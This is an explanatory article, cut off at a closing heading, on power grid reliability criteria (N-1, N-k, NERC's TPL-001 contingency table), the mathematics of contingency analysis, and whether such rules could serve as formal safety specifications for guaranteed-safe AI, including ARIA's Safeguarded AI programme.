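# Grid reliability rules as formal safety specifications: N-1, N-k and probabilistic criteria

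## Power grids, reliability rules and safety specifications

A power grid is a network of generators, transformers and high-voltage lines that carries electricity from power stations to consumers. Storing electricity in bulk is still expensive, so generation has to match demand from second to second, and equipment can fail without warning, for example when lightning strikes a line or a generator trips. Grid operators therefore follow written reliability rules. The best known is the N-1 criterion, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the unplanned loss of any single component. Engineers call such a loss a contingency, and N is the number of components in service.

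Rules of this sort closely resemble mathematical constraints, which is why some AI safety researchers are interested in them. These researchers want to prove that an AI system will stay within stated bounds before anyone gives it control of something dangerous. Such a proof needs an exact statement of the bounds, which nobody has for most human activities. Grid engineers have been writing down the bounds for their systems for sixty years. Whether those rules are exact enough for a proof depends on how grids fail and how the rules came about.

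### How the loss of one line loads the others

An operator can instruct a power station to produce more or less, but on most lines nobody can instruct the power which way to go. Current spreads over every available path at once, in proportions that follow from the physics of the circuit. Roughly, each path's share is inversely proportional to its reactance, the opposition that a line presents to alternating current. If one of two paths has twice the reactance of the other, it carries a third of the power and the other path carries two thirds, whatever the owners of the lines have agreed by contract. (Some special equipment, such as phase-shifting transformers and direct-current links, does let operators steer flows.)

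In a small example, area A generates power at $20 per megawatt-hour, while area B has 700 MW of load (demand) and local generation at $60. Three identical parallel lines join the two areas, and each can carry 200 MW continuously or 250 MW for 15 minutes. Each megawatt-hour that B imports saves $40. If cost were the only concern, B would import 600 MW, with 200 MW on each line, and generate the remaining 100 MW itself.

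Now lightning disconnects one line. Generators in A are still producing the same power and customers in B are still using it, so the load on each of the two surviving lines automatically rises to 300 MW within a fraction of a second. That is 50 MW above each line's 15-minute limit. An overloaded conductor heats up, expands and sags, and it may sag into a tree unless a protective relay, the automatic switch that guards the line, disconnects it first. Either way, the whole 600 MW shifts to the last line, which cannot carry it, and area B is left with 100 MW of generation for 700 MW of load. Engineers call this chain of outages cascading. Overheating takes minutes, which leaves some time to act, but voltage and stability problems can develop in seconds.

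Operators classify a grid's condition into named states. In the normal state, every flow and voltage is within its limits and would stay there after any contingency on an agreed list. In the alert state, everything is still within limits, but at least one listed contingency would cause a violation. In the emergency state, at least one limit is already violated. European rules add two more states, for blackout and restoration. With imports of 400 MW, the example grid is in the normal state, because each line carries 133 MW and, if one fails, the other two carry 200 MW each. With imports of 600 MW it is in the alert state, and the lightning strike moves it to the emergency state.

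In the alert state, every light in area B is on and no meter shows an overload, just as in the normal state. The two states differ only in a calculation about a failure that has not happened. Reliability rules mostly concern such hypothetical failures, so checking compliance requires a model of the grid as well as measurements from it.

### Planning, operation and adequacy

Planners and operators also apply the rules over different time horizons. Planners simulate the grid years ahead using forecast demand, and if it fails the test they can build a fourth line. Operators work from days to minutes ahead with the equipment they have, some of it out for maintenance, and their main remedy is to change which generators run. In the example, an operator who finds the grid in the alert state has to cut imports and pay for the $60 plant. Both groups use the term N-1, but their lists of failures and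 available remedies differ, so a controller that satisfies the planning version may not satisfy the operating one.

Adequacy, by contrast, concerns whether there is enough generation at all. Suppose the operator holds imports at 400 MW, and on a cold evening only 250 MW of plant in area B is working. The lines are secure against any single loss, but B is still 50 MW short. Because nobody can promise that a shortage will never occur, planners usually measure adequacy by the expected number of days or hours a year in which resources fall short of demand. Adequacy has therefore had a probabilistic criterion for decades, while security rules have mostly listed the sudden failures that the grid must withstand.

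### Where N-1 came from and who writes the rules now

N-1 has no single inventor. Utilities kept spare lines and generators long before they had a formal rule requiring them. In the 1960s, according to Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 2*, North American companies voluntarily followed shared operating criteria alongside local planning guidelines. On 9 November 1965, a relay disconnected one of five lines carrying power away from a hydroelectric station near Niagara Falls. The line had no fault, but its load had grown past the level at which engineers had set the relay to trip. The flow shifted to the other four lines, which disconnected one after another within seconds. The disturbance spread, and about 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario lost power.

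The industry responded by creating reliability councils. IEEE Power & Energy Magazine dates the first, the Northeast Power Coordinating Council, to January 1966. The body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) followed in 1968. For decades it had no legal power to enforce its criteria. According to the chronology in Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 11*, the rules became stricter after each large failure. A western blackout in 1996 led to a regional compliance programme in 1997, and the blackout of August 2003 led to an Energy Policy Act that made standards mandatory in the United States. In 2006 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) designated NERC as the organisation to write the standards.

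*August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's report on the 2003 blackout, lists seven concepts on which NERC's standards rest. N-1 is one of them. Others include keeping generation and demand in continuous balance, holding voltages to schedule, and monitoring flows against thermal limits. Several of these supply the limits that an N-1 test applies, so formalising N-1 also means formalising much of the rest.

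NERC still drafts the North American standards. Industry members vote on each draft, NERC's board adopts the result, and in the United States FERC must approve it. In the European Union, the operating rules are European Commission regulations. ENTSO-E, the association of transmission system operators (the companies that run the transmission grids), works out much of the detail, and the regulators' agency, ACER, decides on the common methods. In Australia, the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC) makes the rules, and the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs the grid under them.

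### Guaranteed-safe AI

Developers mostly judge an AI system by trying it on many inputs and by asking skilled people to make it misbehave. These tests can uncover faults but cannot show that none remain. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes equipping systems with a quantitative safety guarantee, and calls any approach that builds one from the following three components guaranteed-safe AI. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it fails to.

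For the two-area grid, the world model would contain the circuit equations, the line ratings and the range of possible loads. The specification would be some version of N-1. The verifier would have to show that, for any load in area B from 0 to 700 MW, the controller never chooses an import level that breaks the rule.

Under the formal definition, the specification should encode society's risk criteria, ideally settled by collective deliberation. The world model has to cover every future effect of the system that bears on the specification, erring on the side of caution where it can. Grid rules meet the deliberation condition rather well, since industry has voted on them and public regulators have reviewed them. Few other fields could offer an AI developer a safety rule with that history. Coverage is harder to achieve, because if the model omits a way for the grid to fail, the proof doesn't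 cover that failure.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also grades each component. Specifications range from level 0, no specification, to level 7, a complete encoding of everything people might want in every context. A formalised N-1 rule would belong at about level 3, which covers hand-written specifications of limited properties that are fairly easy to express formally. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10, and strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the verifier can quantify how much of the space of possibilities it has not covered.

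The framework allows a world model to include both Bayesian uncertainty, which comes with probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, where the modeller knows what might happen but not how likely it is, so the verifier has to check every one of those possibilities. An N-1 list treats failures in the Knightian way, so a line that fails yearly counts the same as a transformer that fails once in forty years. A risk-based criterion, which weighs failures by probability and consequence, treats them in the Bayesian way.

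Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough. They argue that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, that a model at least makes them explicit, and that the guarantee can allow for the model being wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a grid controller that acts every five minutes, with ε equal to 1 in 10,000, this bound is about 97% over a day (288 steps) but roughly 3 in 100,000 over a year (105,120 steps). The actual probability should be higher, since most modelling errors would do no harm, but a proof about a grid still guarantees little over long periods unless the model is extremely good or somebody keeps checking it.

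Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues warn that a proxy for safety may track actual safety in ordinary use but stop doing so once a capable system optimises against it. Reliability rules are proxies of this kind, and human caution currently gives grids some protection. Dalrymple (2025) observes in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* that operators do not know precisely how close they are to a blackout, and so they keep extra plant ready. Dalrymple counts that as waste, and much of it may be. But a controller that minimises cost would run the two-area grid at the written limit in every hour when the prices differ, removing any safety that the operators' unwritten margin had provided.

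### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The most prominent attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. ARIA committed £59 million to it over four years, with David Dalrymple as its first director. The programme's original thesis, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), described a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would work out the real-world consequences of another AI system's actions and keep it within agreed specifications. Its first example of a possible demonstration was balancing electricity grids. Potential savings were part of the appeal. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) put the cost of balancing Britain's grid at £7 billion for 2022/3, while Dalrymple's article of June 2025 gives a little over £3 billion a year. The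 two figures are hard to reconcile, but savings of even a few per cent would be substantial on either.

That article also contains the plainest account of how the scheme would work on a grid. Experts, with help from AI, translate requirements such as a minimum voltage into equations. The AI system must prove that its actions keep every such quantity within bounds, and a separate program checks the proof before anyone deploys the system. Operators then monitor whether the real grid still matches the model, because the guarantee holds only while it does. To show why testing falls short, Dalrymple imagines a cyberattack that makes several substations fail at once. This is a fair objection to testing, but it applies equally to N-1, which covers the loss of only one component. Even a controller with a flawless proof of N-1 compliance would have no guarantee during such an attack.

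In November 2025 the programme cancelled an £18 million effort to develop specialised machine learning. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had repeatedly exceeded expectations and would probably acquire the needed skills by default. ARIA (2024) had also planned two phases of work on applications, the first with £5.4 million for about ten teams and the second with £8.4 million. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme then dropped the second phase for cyber-physical systems, which include power grids, and chose to concentrate on cybersecurity. First-phase projects, some of them on power grids, were to run to their scheduled end.

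Nora Ammann took over as director in spring 2026. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, still names grid balancing as a possible eventual use of the tools, and lists dispatch and transmission planning as candidate domains. It also concedes that directly proving that a neural network keeps a grid stable may be infeasible, and suggests training a second mathematical object, a certificate, that is hard to find but easy to check. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. In early December 2026, ARIA's open call was for verified security software and the call that had mentioned energy networks was in the archive, so the programme's new money is no longer going to the grid.

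### What a rule must satisfy to serve as a specification

None of this settles whether the reliability rules themselves are suitable as formal safety specifications. A verifier can work only with what is stated mathematically, so any rule has to pass some tests, regardless of who wrote it or how well it has served human engineers.

Every quantity in the rule needs a definition. Suppose the two-area grid imports 500 MW, so that each of the three lines carries 167 MW. If one line fails, the other two carry 250 MW each, which is within their 15-minute rating but above their continuous rating. A rule that says only that lines must not overload is therefore ambiguous. An engineer would ask which rating applies, but a specification for a verifier must state it beforehand, along with whatever the operator may do during the 15 minutes.

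It must be possible to list the members of every set in the rule, especially the set of failures. "Any single component" is ambiguous when two of the three lines hang from the same towers, because one fallen tower would disconnect both. Imports of 400 MW pass if the list includes only the loss of each individual line, but fail if it also includes a fallen tower, because the remaining line would have to carry all 400 MW. Continuous quantities such as load cannot be listed value by value, but the rule can give upper and lower bounds instead.

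The rule must also give a yes-or-no answer for any state the grid might enter. Suppose one of three lines is out for maintenance and the other two carry 400 MW between them. No limit is broken, but losing another line would leave one line carrying all 400 MW. The rule must specify whether the criterion starts afresh from the two lines in service or still counts failures from the original three. Phrases such as "where practicable" don't meet this requirement, because two competent engineers can read them differently. A rule can use probabilities and still meet it. "The chance of a blackout this year is below one in a thousand" is true or false once a model assigns every failure a probability, although people may dispute the model.

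These tests check only form. The three-entry list passes all of them, and a verifier could correctly prove that a controller obeys the list on a grid where one falling tower would black out area B.

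## Write the N-1 rule as a formula

For a grid in a given situation s, the N-1 criterion comes down to one line:

∀ c ∈ C ∃ u ∈ U(c) : x(s, c, u, t) ∈ L(t) for every t from 0 to T

In words, for every contingency c on the list C, there is a permitted response u that keeps the modelled state x within the limits L for the required time T.

The situation s specifies which lines and generators are in service, how much each generator produces and how much power customers use. U(c) is the set of responses that the rules allow after failure c. If "do nothing" is the only one, the grid has to stay within its limits without intervention. The state x consists of the flows and voltages that a model predicts t minutes after the failure. The limits depend on t because a line can carry more power for 15 minutes than indefinitely.

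"For every c there is a u" means that the operator can see which line has failed before choosing a response. The reverse order, "there is a u such that for every c", would require a single response that works for every failure on the list. Wehenkel (2019) describes the operator's task the same way in *Probabilistic Reliability Management for Electric Power Systems Operation*. The operator chooses a preventive action for the present situation and prepares a corrective action for each contingency. The preventive action limits which corrective actions are available, because a power station that hasn't been started can't help ten minutes after a failure.

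For N-k, the list C contains every possible set of k components. Mai, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies*, write each failure as a string of N zeros and ones, with a one for each of the k lost components. Engineers also use a weaker rule, N-1-1, in which the operator has time to adjust the grid between the first loss and the second. If the two-area grid loses a line while importing 400 MW and the operator then cuts imports to 200 MW, the grid can lose another line and stay within its continuous ratings. Importing 400 MW therefore passes N-1-1 but fails N-2, where both lines fail at once, as with the fallen tower.

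### Where a lost line's power goes

Evaluating the formula requires calculating the flows after each failure. The usual shortcut is the line outage distribution factor, which *Circuit-theoretic Line Outage Distribution Factor* (2022) defines as the change in power on a monitored line divided by the power the lost line was carrying. In the three-line example, the factor is ½ because the two surviving lines are identical and share the lost flow equally.

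In a real grid the answer is rarely obvious, so the calculation simulates the outage with the line still in place. Suppose the line to be removed carries f megawatts from A to B, and an imaginary T megawatts is injected at A and withdrawn at B. A third of the extra power flows through each line, so the line to be removed now carries f + T/3. Setting this equal to T gives T = 1.5f. The line then carries exactly the imaginary power, so removing it together with the injection and withdrawal doesn't change the flows in the rest of the grid. Each of the other lines has gained T/3, or half of f, which matches the rise from 133 to 200 MW at imports of 400 MW.

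The general formula is d = Φₘ / (1 − Φₖ). For a transfer between the two ends of the lost line, Φₖ is the share that the lost line carries and Φₘ is the share that the monitored line carries. Here d is ⅓ ÷ ⅔. If the lost line is the only link between two parts of the grid, it carries the whole transfer, so the denominator is zero. *Line Failure Localization of Power Networks Part I* (2020) notes that the formula holds only while the remaining grid is connected. A checker needs separate rules for failures that split the grid.

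These factors come from the DC model, a linear approximation of alternating-current grids, despite its name. It ignores voltage problems and reactive power, the part of the flow that sustains voltages but delivers no energy. The model is very fast because the factors depend on the network's layout and not on how much power is flowing.

The effects of two losses don't simply add up. At 400 MW, each single loss adds 67 MW to the third line, so adding the two effects predicts 267 MW. The true figure is 400 MW, because each single-loss calculation assumed that the other doomed line would be there to take half. Thacker (2026), in *Minimum Bounding Sets for N-1-1 Branch Contingencies Under Thermal and Voltage Limits*, gives the exact rule in the DC model. If lines k and j fail, the flow on line m changes by

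[(dₘₖ + dₘⱼdⱼₖ) fₖ + (dₘⱼ + dₘₖdₖⱼ) fⱼ] / (1 − dₖⱼdⱼₖ)

where dₘₖ is the share of k's flow that m picks up when k alone fails, and so on. With every factor equal to ½ and both lines carrying f, this comes to 1.5f ÷ 0.75, or 2f, as it should. Everything on the right-hand side comes from single-failure calculations, and several of the faster search methods depend on that.

### The price of each extra failure

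Suppose C contains only the three lines, the operator cannot act after a failure, and each line must stay within its continuous rating of 200 MW. If the rule covers k simultaneous losses, the remaining 3 − k lines must carry all the imports, so imports cannot exceed 200 × (3 − k) MW. Every 100 MW that area B generates at $60 per MWh instead of importing at $20 costs an extra $4,000 an hour.

| Rule | Highest imports | Flow per line before failure | Flow per surviving line | Extra cost per hour |
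|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lines in service | 600 MW | 200 MW | – | $0 |
| N-1 | 400 MW | 133 MW | 200 MW | $8,000 |
| N-2 | 200 MW | 67 MW | 200 MW | $16,000 |

If the price gap and the demand lasted all year, N-1 would cost about $70 million and N-2 about $140 million. Customers in B pay this cost every hour, including the vast majority of hours when no line fails.

### Counting the cases

A grid with N components has N!/(k!(N − k)!) sets of k components. For 10,000 components that means 10,000 single failures, about 50 million pairs and about 167 billion triples.

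Large grids have many more components than that. Detailed models of the American grid are confidential, so researchers build fictitious ones of similar size. The largest grid in *EPIGRIDS* (Snodgrass, Greene and colleagues, 2026) covers the territory of the US Eastern Interconnection with 88,429 lines, 37,717 transformers and nearly 7,000 generating units. A full analysis of its single outages ran to completion, but an analysis of every pair of outages would have to cover almost 9 billion cases.

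Supercomputers can check every pair of failures on a medium-sized list. In a project that began in 2012, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) solved a million double failures of the western North American grid within half a minute on 10,240 processor cores, according to PNNL's *Achievements*. At that rate, 50 million pairs would take 25 minutes, 167 billion triples would take 58 days, and sets of four would take about 400 years. Checking time also grows steeply on small grids. When Mai and colleagues ran an exhaustive check of a standard test grid with only 39 buses (the nodes where lines, generators and loads meet), single outages took a fraction of a second and sets of six took more than three hours.

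### How control rooms check the rule

A control room tests the formula on one situation at a time. It first finds s using a program called a state estimator, which calculates the voltage at every bus from a model of the network and field measurements. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, receives data from hundreds of thousands of points every four seconds, according to its *Markets & Operations*. A second program, real-time contingency analysis, then removes each listed component from the estimated state in turn and calculates the new flows and voltages.

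*Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to do this. The first, a full AC power flow, solves the nonlinear equations for each failure, including voltages and reactive power. The second uses distribution factors and the DC model, and is quicker but less detailed. Screening methods use the quick calculation to rank the failures, then run the full one only for those that look worst.

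Anderson and colleagues describe a case much like the two-area grid. On a training simulator, one of three parallel lines is out of service and the other two are each at 70% of their limit. An operator can estimate that losing another line would load the last one to 140%. The software calculates 134.8%. If the two lines have equal ratings, the remaining line takes about 93% of the lost flow and the rest of the network carries the remainder. The operator's estimate is good enough to prompt action, but a verifier would need the software's figure and some bound on its error.

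The list of contingencies that operators check is shorter than "any single component" suggests. According to Anderson and colleagues, operators include equipment above 99 kilovolts and generators of at least 50 MW, plus credible pairs such as two lines on the same tower. For the whole western grid, this can mean more than 9,000 cases per run. The fictitious western grid in Snodgrass and colleagues has about 35,600 components, many at lower voltages. Li, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2017) report that PJM assessed about 6,000 contingencies every minute but did not evaluate every contingency in its database at all times.

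In some cases the full power flow fails to converge. Operators treat this as a possible voltage collapse and usually call an engineer, who decides whether the danger is real or the model contains a mistake. An automated checker would need a rule for these cases, and the cautious rule is to count them all as violations.

NERC's *Transmission Operations*, the operating standard for transmission companies, requires a "Real-time Assessment" at least once every 30 minutes. Reliability coordinators, which oversee wider regions, have the same duty under a separate standard. Most utilities run the assessment every five minutes, which leaves time to fix a program that crashes. *Transmission Operations* doesn't prescribe a method. NERC's guidance document *Real-time Assessment* (2017) allows a company to use distribution factors, or limits from earlier offline studies, if it updates them as the grid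 changes.

These duties are looser than the formula. The company must carry out the assessment, and if it finds that the grid has exceeded a system operating limit (a thermal, voltage or stability limit), it must start its plan for dealing with it. NERC forbids operating beyond a limit for longer than a set time only if violating that limit could cause instability or cascading. A grid that drifts into the alert state just after one assessment can stay there unnoticed for nearly 30 minutes without anyone breaching the rule on assessments. Requiring the formula to hold at every moment would therefore make an AI controller's specification stricter than the standard for human operators. The controller's proof would also have to cover every situation the controller might create, whereas operators check only the one they are in.

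### Finding dangerous combinations without testing them all

*The most frequent N-k line outages occur in motifs* (2022) summarises industry practice as covering all single contingencies and some multiple ones. A proof of N-2 or beyond must cover all the relevant multiple contingencies, and much of the research aims to rule out the unchecked ones without simulating them.

Kaplunovich and Turitsyn (2013), in *Fast selection of N-2 contingencies for online security assessment*, observe that most pairs of failures are harmless in a grid that already passes N-1, because each single failure has a modest effect and most pairs of components are too far apart to interact much. Their algorithm calculates an upper bound on the combined effect of each pair and discards the pair if the bound is within the limits. It then tightens the bounds and repeats. On a model of the Polish grid with 3,269 lines,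 four rounds cut 5,341,546 pairs of lines to 5,750 candidates, of which 524 were dangerous. The method can raise false alarms but, within the DC model, it cannot miss a dangerous pair.

The Polish model fails N-2 because it has 524 dangerous pairs. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to check the rule, but they don't make a grid comply with it. The results also go out of date quickly. When Kaplunovich and Turitsyn tested pairs of generators, they found 89 dangerous pairs out of 20,706. Raising demand and generation by 5% increased that to 1,473, and raising them by 10% increased it to 5,492.

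Pairing up the worst single failures is an unsafe shortcut. Thacker constructs a four-bus grid in which losing either of two lines leaves the flow on a third unchanged, but losing both raises it from 1.7 to 30 MW. One of the two lines is idle at first, so its loss has no effect. If the other fails, the idle line carries its power instead. If both fail, that power can only flow through the third line. A ranking based on single failures would put this pair last.

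Thacker's search calculates an upper bound for every pair and examines the pairs in descending order of that bound. It stops once the next bound is no higher than the worst result found, because no remaining pair can be worse. On public test systems of up to 2,869 buses, it found the same worst cases as an exhaustive check, with 130 to 3,800 times fewer evaluations for line flows. The guarantee is exact only for linear models. Kaplunovich and Turitsyn likewise leave open whether their method can extend to the full AC equations, or avoid exponential growth as k rises.

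*A Decoupled Approach for Modeling N-k Interdiction with Induced Failures* (2026) treats the problem as a contest in which an imaginary attacker picks k lines to disconnect, and a defender then adjusts generators and cuts off as little load as possible. This matches the formula's structure, with a worst-case c followed by the best available u. If the worst attack forces no loss of load, the grid satisfies N-k for line failures, even when load shedding is not a permitted response. Proving this requires finding the true worst attack. A search that stops early may find an attack that forces a loss of load, which shows that the grid breaks the rule, but finding none doesn't show that the grid obeys it.

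Mai and colleagues train a generative model to propose severe multiple failures for the grid's present condition, then check each proposal with a full AC power flow. If a fraction p of the proposals are severe, the chance that B independent proposals include none is (1 − p)ᴮ. With p at 5%, 90 proposals give a 99% chance of finding at least one. On test grids of up to 118 buses, about 90% of the proposals fell in the high-severity band, so the method finds severe failures efficiently. It is useful for challenging a claim of N-k security but of little use for proving one, because finding one severe failure is a much weaker result than finding them all, and p is estimated from past conditions.

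### The blanks in the formula

Even for single failures, the formula can't be evaluated until somebody specifies the model, the list, the limits, the responses and the time allowed. For example, importing 450 MW instead of 400 MW would save $2,000 an hour. If one line fails, the other two carry 225 MW each, which is again between the continuous and 15-minute ratings.

If the 15-minute rating applies, the grid passes when T is ten minutes, even with no response. If T is an hour, it passes only if U(c) allows the operator to replace 50 MW of imports with local generation and the plant can deliver that power within 15 minutes. Some of these entries lie outside the operating standard, because NERC tells transmission operators to use their reliability coordinator's methodology to judge whether they have exceeded a limit.

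The choice of model can also change whether a grid passes the N-1 test. Control-room software generally compares the steady states before and after a failure, which assumes that the grid gets safely from one to the other. Anderson and colleagues warn that it may not after the loss of a large generator or a key line, when violent power swings can disconnect more equipment. The software also generally leaves in service any component that would trip next, so it can understate a cascade. *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (2026) proposes an extra layer that picks out failures whose first moments should be simulated in detail.

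As for the list, adding the fallen tower would make the grid fail under either rating.

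## List the failures: the North American planning standard

North American planners do have the fallen tower on their list. NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements* (TPL-001-5.1) sorts failures into categories P0 to P7. For each category, Table 1 lists the starting condition, the event, the type of electrical fault and whether the planner may cut off customers. The table is about as close as working engineers have come to writing out the set C.

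TPL-001-5.1 took effect on 1 July 2023. Its successor, TPL-001-6, deals with wind, solar and battery plants, which connect to the grid through power electronics. It passed its final industry ballot on 23 July 2026 and went on to NERC's board (Henry, 2026, *August 2026 NERC Update*). FERC set a filing deadline of 4 November 2026 (NERC, *Project 2025-04 Order No. 901 Planning Studies*). TPL-001-5.1 still governs; the last major revision took effect three and a half years after FERC approved it in January 2020. Anyone formalising the standard should expect changes, because NERC's (2025) proposal for the new version allowed for amendments to Table 1 itself.

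### What Table 1 contains

Most entries start with a fault, which is a short circuit. Relays detect it, and circuit breakers, which are large switches, disconnect the faulted equipment in a fraction of a second. A three-phase fault shorts all three conductors of a line together, while a single-line-to-ground fault shorts one conductor to ground. The three-phase fault is more severe, and NERC accepts a passed three-phase study as evidence that the grid would also survive the milder fault. The fault type matters when simulating the first few seconds, but once the grid has settled, only which equipment is disconnected matters.

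After every event from P1 to P7, the grid must stay stable without cascading or splitting into uncontrolled islands, and flows and voltages must return to within their limits. Customers supplied only through the lost equipment will unavoidably lose power, and the table allows this. It specifies whether an operator or an automatic scheme may also disconnect other customers to relieve the remaining grid. NERC calls these disconnections non-consequential load loss, and "load shedding" below refers only to them. A parallel column covers firm transmission service, meaning deliveries sold as uninterruptible. It follows the same pattern, except that planners may cut a delivery if other generators are obliged to make up the power.

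P0 is the grid with nothing lost. P1 is what most people mean by N-1, the loss of one generator, line, transformer, shunt device (such as a capacitor bank that supports voltage) or one pole of a direct-current line.

P2 also counts as a single contingency, although some of its events remove several components at once. One is a fault on a bus section, a conductor that joins several lines inside a substation. Another is a fault inside a breaker, which forces the equipment on both sides out of service.

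P3 and P6 are forms of N-1-1, with time to adjust the grid between the two losses. In P3, the first loss is a generator, and the planner normally may not shed load after the second. In P6, each loss is a line, transformer, shunt device or direct-current pole, and the planner may shed load.

In P4 a breaker sticks when it should open to clear a fault, and in P5 part of the protection system fails. In both cases backup equipment has to clear the fault, which takes longer and usually disconnects more of the grid. P7 covers the loss of two adjacent circuits on the same towers, or of both poles of a direct-current line.

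For several of these events, the planner may shed load only at 300 kV or below. The table makes an exception for the failure of a bus-tie breaker, which joins two bus sections and can take out both if it fails. In that case, the planner may shed load at any voltage.

### The list for one substation

Suppose the three lines of the two-area grid end in area B at a 230 kV substation with two bus sections joined by a bus-tie breaker. Section 1 connects lines 1 and 2, which share towers for several miles, and a transformer feeding the local 115 kV network. Section 2 connects line 3, a 100 MW generator and a second transformer. Each of these six components has its own breaker. The last column shows the number of events that arise from this equipment alone.

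| Category | What fails | Fault simulated | Load shedding | Events here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | Nothing | None | No | – |
| P1 | One generator, line, transformer, shunt device or DC pole | Three-phase (one line to ground for a DC pole) | Only under footnote 12 | 6 |
| P2 | A line opens at one end | None | Only under footnote 12 | 3 |
| P2 | A bus section, or the inside of an ordinary breaker | One line to ground | Only at 300 kV or below | 8 |
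| P2 | The inside of a bus-tie breaker | One line to ground | Yes | 1 |
| P3 | A generator, then any P1 component | As in P1 | Only under footnote 12 | 5 |
| P4 | A breaker sticks while clearing a fault | One line to ground | Only at 300 kV or below (bus-tie breaker: yes) | 14 |
| P5 | A protection component without a backup | One line to ground | Only at 300 kV or below | Up to 8 |
| P6 | A line, transformer, shunt device or DC pole, then another | As in P1 | Yes | 10 |
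| P7 | Two adjacent circuits on shared towers, or both poles of a DC line | One line to ground | Yes | 1 |

Six components therefore produce as many as 56 events. The P4 count comes from six faults on components whose own breaker sticks, six bus faults where an ordinary breaker sticks, and two bus faults where the bus-tie breaker sticks. The P5 count depends on the equipment, and falls to zero if every protection component has a backup. But if the substation has one unmonitored battery supply for all its relays, a single dead battery could leave every local breaker unable to open.

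Many of these events leave the same equipment out of service. A fault on bus section 1 disconnects lines 1 and 2 and the first transformer, and so does a fault on line 1 when its breaker sticks. If backup protection always disconnects whole bus sections, the 56 events produce only 24 different sets of lost equipment. A steady-state check could cover just those 24 sets, but a stability check needs more cases, because events that disconnect the same equipment can have faults of different lengths, and a longer fault disturbs the generators more.

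The lost components alone don't determine whether the grid passes, so each entry in C also has to include the cause, the timing and the permitted responses. When the two-area grid is importing 400 MW, losing any two lines leaves the third 150 MW above its 15-minute rating. If a fallen tower takes out lines 1 and 2, the event is P7, and the grid can pass if an automatic scheme sheds at least 150 MW at once and the planner has a way to remove the other 50 MW within 15 minutes. If one line fails and the operator has time to cut imports before the next fails, the event is P6. If lines 1 and 3 fail independently with no time between them, the event is N-2 proper, which the standard classes as extreme and gives no pass criterion.

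Even if the substation ran at 345 kV, above the 300 kV threshold for the stricter rule, a literal reading of the standard would still allow load shedding after a fault on bus section 1. Footnote 1 tells planners to use the lowest voltage among the components removed, and footnote 5 assigns an ordinary transformer the voltage of its low side. The fault removes a transformer with a 115 kV side, so the stricter rule doesn't apply. A programmer who encoded only the main table would apply it by mistake.

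### The numbers in the footnotes

Footnote 12 allows load shedding "in limited circumstances" for P1, P3 and the opening of a line without a fault, where it is otherwise banned. In plans for the next five years, companies in the United States may shed no more than 75 MW under this exception. In other countries, the national authorities decide the amount.

The planner must first put the proposal through an open stakeholder process, disclosing how often the shedding is likely to happen, how long it would last and what alternatives exist. For plans covering the coming year, if either the amount is 25 MW or more or the failure is above 300 kV, the planner must then make sure that retail electricity regulators do not object, and NERC checks for harm to the wider grid.

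In the two-area grid, the allowance would raise imports from 400 to 475 MW. If a line failed, the other two would carry 237.5 MW each, which they can do for 15 minutes. Shedding 75 MW in that time would bring them back to 200 MW each. The extra imports would save $3,000 an hour, so it matters whether the allowance is 75 MW rather than 50 or 100.

FERC approved the 75 MW cap in Order 786 (Federal Register, 2013). NERC's earlier proposal had allowed load shedding after any documented, open stakeholder process. FERC sent that back in 2012, saying it didn't define the permissible circumstances and could lead to inconsistent decisions. NERC returned in 2013 with the cap and a tighter procedure, which FERC accepted as a "blend of specific quantitative and qualitative parameters". The order explains why there is a cap but includes no calculation of the 75 MW from costs or outage data, though NERC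 may have made one. FERC told NERC to report after two years on how companies used the footnote, and said that its use should be rare. Under the previous rules, about a tenth of registered planners had relied on planned load shedding.

The procedure is harder to formalise than the cap. MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, asked which bodies counted as regulators and whether a comment from agency staff would show that an agency "does not object". FERC declined to define the regulators more narrowly, because each state divides regulatory responsibilities differently. A verifier can't work out from the state of the grid whether a regulator objects, so somebody would have to supply that as an input.

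Footnote 11 exempts circuits that share towers or a right-of-way for one mile or less. Order 786 doesn't discuss this exemption. A plausible defence is that lines often have to run together for a short distance as they leave a substation, and that a few shared towers are less likely to fail than a hundred. But this defence relies on probability, which the table doesn't otherwise assign, and a tower that falls may well be one of those few. The footnote also doesn't specify whether separate stretches add up, so two lines that share towers for 0.6 miles at each end might or might not be exempt.

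A third number, the minimum length for maintenance outages, has been removed. The version that FERC approved in 2013 required planners to consider known maintenance outages only if they lasted at least six months. NERC had proposed this clear cutoff to remove an ambiguity. FERC objected that shorter outages are common, and that some components matter so much that a single further failure during their maintenance could cut off customers. It suggested a lower threshold or one based on megawatts. The current standard has no threshold, so planners choose outages under a documented procedure or technical rationale, and may not exclude one solely because it is short. The rule now covers more of the dangerous outages, but a program can no longer apply it until a planner has chosen which outages to study.

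### What planners actually simulate

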